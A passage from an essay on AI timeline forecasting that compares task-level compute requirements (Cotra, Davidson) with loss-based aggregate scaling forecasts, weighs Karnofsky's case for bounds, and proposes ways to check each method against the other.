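A serious objection to the aggregate approach is that the forecaster still has to decide what level of performance is enough. Barnett and Besiroglu accept that each task needs its own k-performance, and that for many tasks forecasters may have only intuition to guide them. Choosing one value for nearly all cognitive work therefore reduces a judgement about thousands of tasks to a single number. A forecaster who chose separate values and fitted separate scaling laws for law, medicine and programming would be making a task-level forecast.

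### Which way the errors run

Task-level estimates tend to be too high when forecasters assume that models must learn long tasks through brute-force trial and error, and too low when forecasters leave out the difficulty of obtaining data or building realistic training environments.

The loss-based estimate is meant as an upper bound, so it should be too high. But it could still be too low if the judge is too lenient or the scaling law fails.

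Errors in the compute projection affect both approaches equally, so comparing the dates they produce won't reveal those errors. A loss-based forecast that assumed algorithmic progress as slow as Cotra and Davidson expected would also have given dates that were too late. One commenter on *A proposed method for forecasting AI* thought the most useful part of Cotra's work was how it divided the problem into hardware prices, spending, algorithmic progress and the compute requirement. Barnett's method divides the problem in the same way.

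*Contra Alexander's Half Defence of Bio Anchors* replies that estimating the compute requirement is the hard part. It notes that Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, who has praised Cotra's model, replaced its anchors with his own estimates. But when effective compute grows quickly, the requirement has much less effect on the forecast date.

### Uneven abilities, new methods and the last tasks

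Task-level forecasts can represent uneven abilities, for example by giving programming a low compute requirement and laboratory planning a high one. Forecasts based on aggregate scaling laws don't show this unevenness because they predict average loss. Task-level forecasts lose this advantage when the forecaster assumes that a model able to do one task can do every task with a lower requirement.

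New training methods are also easier to account for when estimating compute task by task. If reinforcement learning greatly reduces the compute needed to learn programming, a forecaster can lower that estimate and leave the others unchanged, though this takes new evidence for every task. An aggregate test score would reflect an improvement that pretraining loss misses, but would overstate it if the test were mostly programming.

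Neither approach works well for the last tasks. A task-level forecaster may have no successful model from which to estimate the compute required, and a single loss threshold leaves out whatever the chosen kind of text doesn't cover. Under the quantization model, rare skills could take an extremely large amount of compute to learn from ordinary text. A developer could reduce that amount for some skills by collecting examples, so the compute needed for the last tasks depends partly on whether anyone can supply the right data.

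### Karnofsky's case for bounds

In *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, Karnofsky agrees with most criticisms of Cotra's method. The method assumes a brute-force way of training that he thinks developers are unlikely to use. It also omits factors that are almost certain to matter, whereas climate modelers try to include each major influence on temperature. He still finds the method useful for deciding which probabilities are hard to defend.

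Cotra projects that by 2060 developers could afford to train models ten times the size of a human brain on tasks that take enormous amounts of computation to try even once. They would have had about 40 years to solve other problems. Karnofsky gives transformative AI a 50% chance by then and finds it hard to understand anyone who gives less than 25% or more than 75%. By 2100, a training run could use as much computation as all animals in history, and he puts the chance by then at two thirds. He considers anything below 10% or above 50% hard to justify for transformative AI by 2036.

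This is a good answer to the complaint that the method is imprecise, but it answers the complaint about testing less well, because nobody can check a bound for 2060 for decades. The bounds also depend on how fast compute grows. The compute for Cotra's evolution anchor, about 10^41 FLOP, would be available in 2037 at tenfold growth and in 2050 at threefold growth, both decades before 2100. But Karnofsky also argues that people need time to collect data and find better algorithms, and more compute won't shorten that time by as much.

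The case for his upper limit for 2036 has weakened too. He set it partly because he thought developers would probably not have enough compute for long-horizon training by then. At tenfold growth, they could meet Cotra's long-horizon requirement in 2034, although slower growth after 2030 would delay this until 2038.

### Choosing an approach and checking it with the other

Task-level estimates, based on actual training runs where possible, are better for predicting when AI could do a particular job or which jobs it could do first. A fitted curve is usually more reliable for predicting how much better the next large model will be on average, provided the model is within an order of magnitude or two of the data. High compute requirements from either approach can help set an outer bound on dates, but only if the forecaster accounts separately for delays unrelated to compute.

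Checking a task-level requirement against the loss-based method means converting it to 2022 algorithms and calculating how much of the resulting model's writing an expert would have to read to identify it as machine-written. The table shows the results with the re-estimated constants and the median slowdown.

| Requirement, 2020 algorithms | Tokens an expert would need |
| --- | --- |
| 10^31 FLOP (Cotra, short horizon) | 8,000 |
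| 10^36 FLOP (Davidson, all cognitive tasks) | 62,000 |
| 10^38 FLOP (Cotra, long horizon) | 140,000 |
| 10^41 FLOP (Cotra, evolution) | 480,000 |

Epoch AI's 80% range for the required k-performance is 2,000 to 222,000 tokens. The top three rows all fall within this range, so this check gives little reason to prefer a short horizon to a long one. The evolution anchor is well above the range, so a forecaster who trusts the loss-based method should doubt that training transformative AI will require 10^41 FLOP.

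The opposite check uses tasks to test the aggregate forecast. Before the next large training run, the forecaster writes down predictions for the model's loss and for its scores on several tasks. If the loss prediction is right but many of the score predictions are wrong, the loss curve may still be useful for predicting averages, but the forecaster shouldn't use it to predict which jobs AI will take over.

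Davidson's estimates can provide such a test over the next few years. At tenfold growth, the largest training run reaches his requirement for 5% of cognitive tasks in 2026 or 2027, and for 20% in 2028. If loss keeps falling as predicted but AI can readily do far less than 20% of those tasks by the end of 2028, his task requirements are probably too low.
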